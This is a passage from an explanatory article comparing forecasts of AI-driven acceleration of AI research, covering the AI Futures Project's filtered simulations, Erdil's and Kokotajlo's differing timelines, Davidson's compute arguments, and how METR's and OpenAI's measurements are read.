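The last method gives the earliest date and is the most fragile. The group's model simulates many possible futures, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive forecaster had given that less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulated futures would pass the filter. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may also be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2 times.

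Lifland and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that they published quickly because they thought the topic was urgent, that the modeling might contain errors, and that they could not reach strong conclusions about why the old model was wrong. They thought errors were very unlikely to overturn the main result. That seems a bit overconfident, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times. In that case, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, and the old forecasts would need much less revision.

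### Ege Erdil's longer forecast

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates their disagreement, because the dates describe different things. A lab could have superhuman AI researchers years before machines can do every job, especially the physical ones. On the question they both answered, one put the chance at one in five and the other at better than even, and Patel reports that neither thought this was a huge difference. Both thought the situation called for a serious plan.

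Erdil's reasons predate the 2026 evidence. In a 2025 essay that Chan and colleagues cite, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress by itself, partly because computing power is also a limit. In their view, AI improves along with the whole economy's supply of chips and data, which grows over decades.

Davidson argues that METR's assessment counts against the strongest version of this argument but does not rule out a chip shortage later. Davidson also raises the possibility that many better methods work only at larger scale, so a lab could not find or use them until it had more chips. Both possibilities are compatible with a doubled pace at one company, so Erdil could accept METR's number and keep a late median forecast.

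Toner and colleagues saw the same pattern at their workshop. When they wrote their report, the leading models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools, which they thought would soon improve. People can disagree about rising automation in the same way. Some see fewer tasks left for humans, while others think AI took the easily specified tasks first and the rest will be harder.

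Toner and colleagues also describe a possibility that fits neither camp well, in which automation keeps creating new work that only people can do. Research could then go much faster and still need people for a long time. Anthropic's staff now spend much of their time directing agents and building tools to keep track of them, which is some evidence for this possibility.

Naam and the AI Futures Project both rely on the labs' own figures but reach nearly opposite conclusions. OpenAI's data on its agents suggest that their tasks are short and that growth between June and October was much slower than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. METR studied how fast models improve, while OpenAI measured how often its agents finish real requests, and the first can double before the second changes much. More figures of these two kinds might not bring Naam and the AI Futures Project closer to agreement.

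The next forecasts come due in 2027, and some will be easier to check than others. Erdil expects AI by then to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Anyone will be able to see whether that has happened. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would be obvious if a company released it. But a lab could reach the earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, with a model it keeps for its own use, and outsiders could be unable to tell for months whether it had done so.
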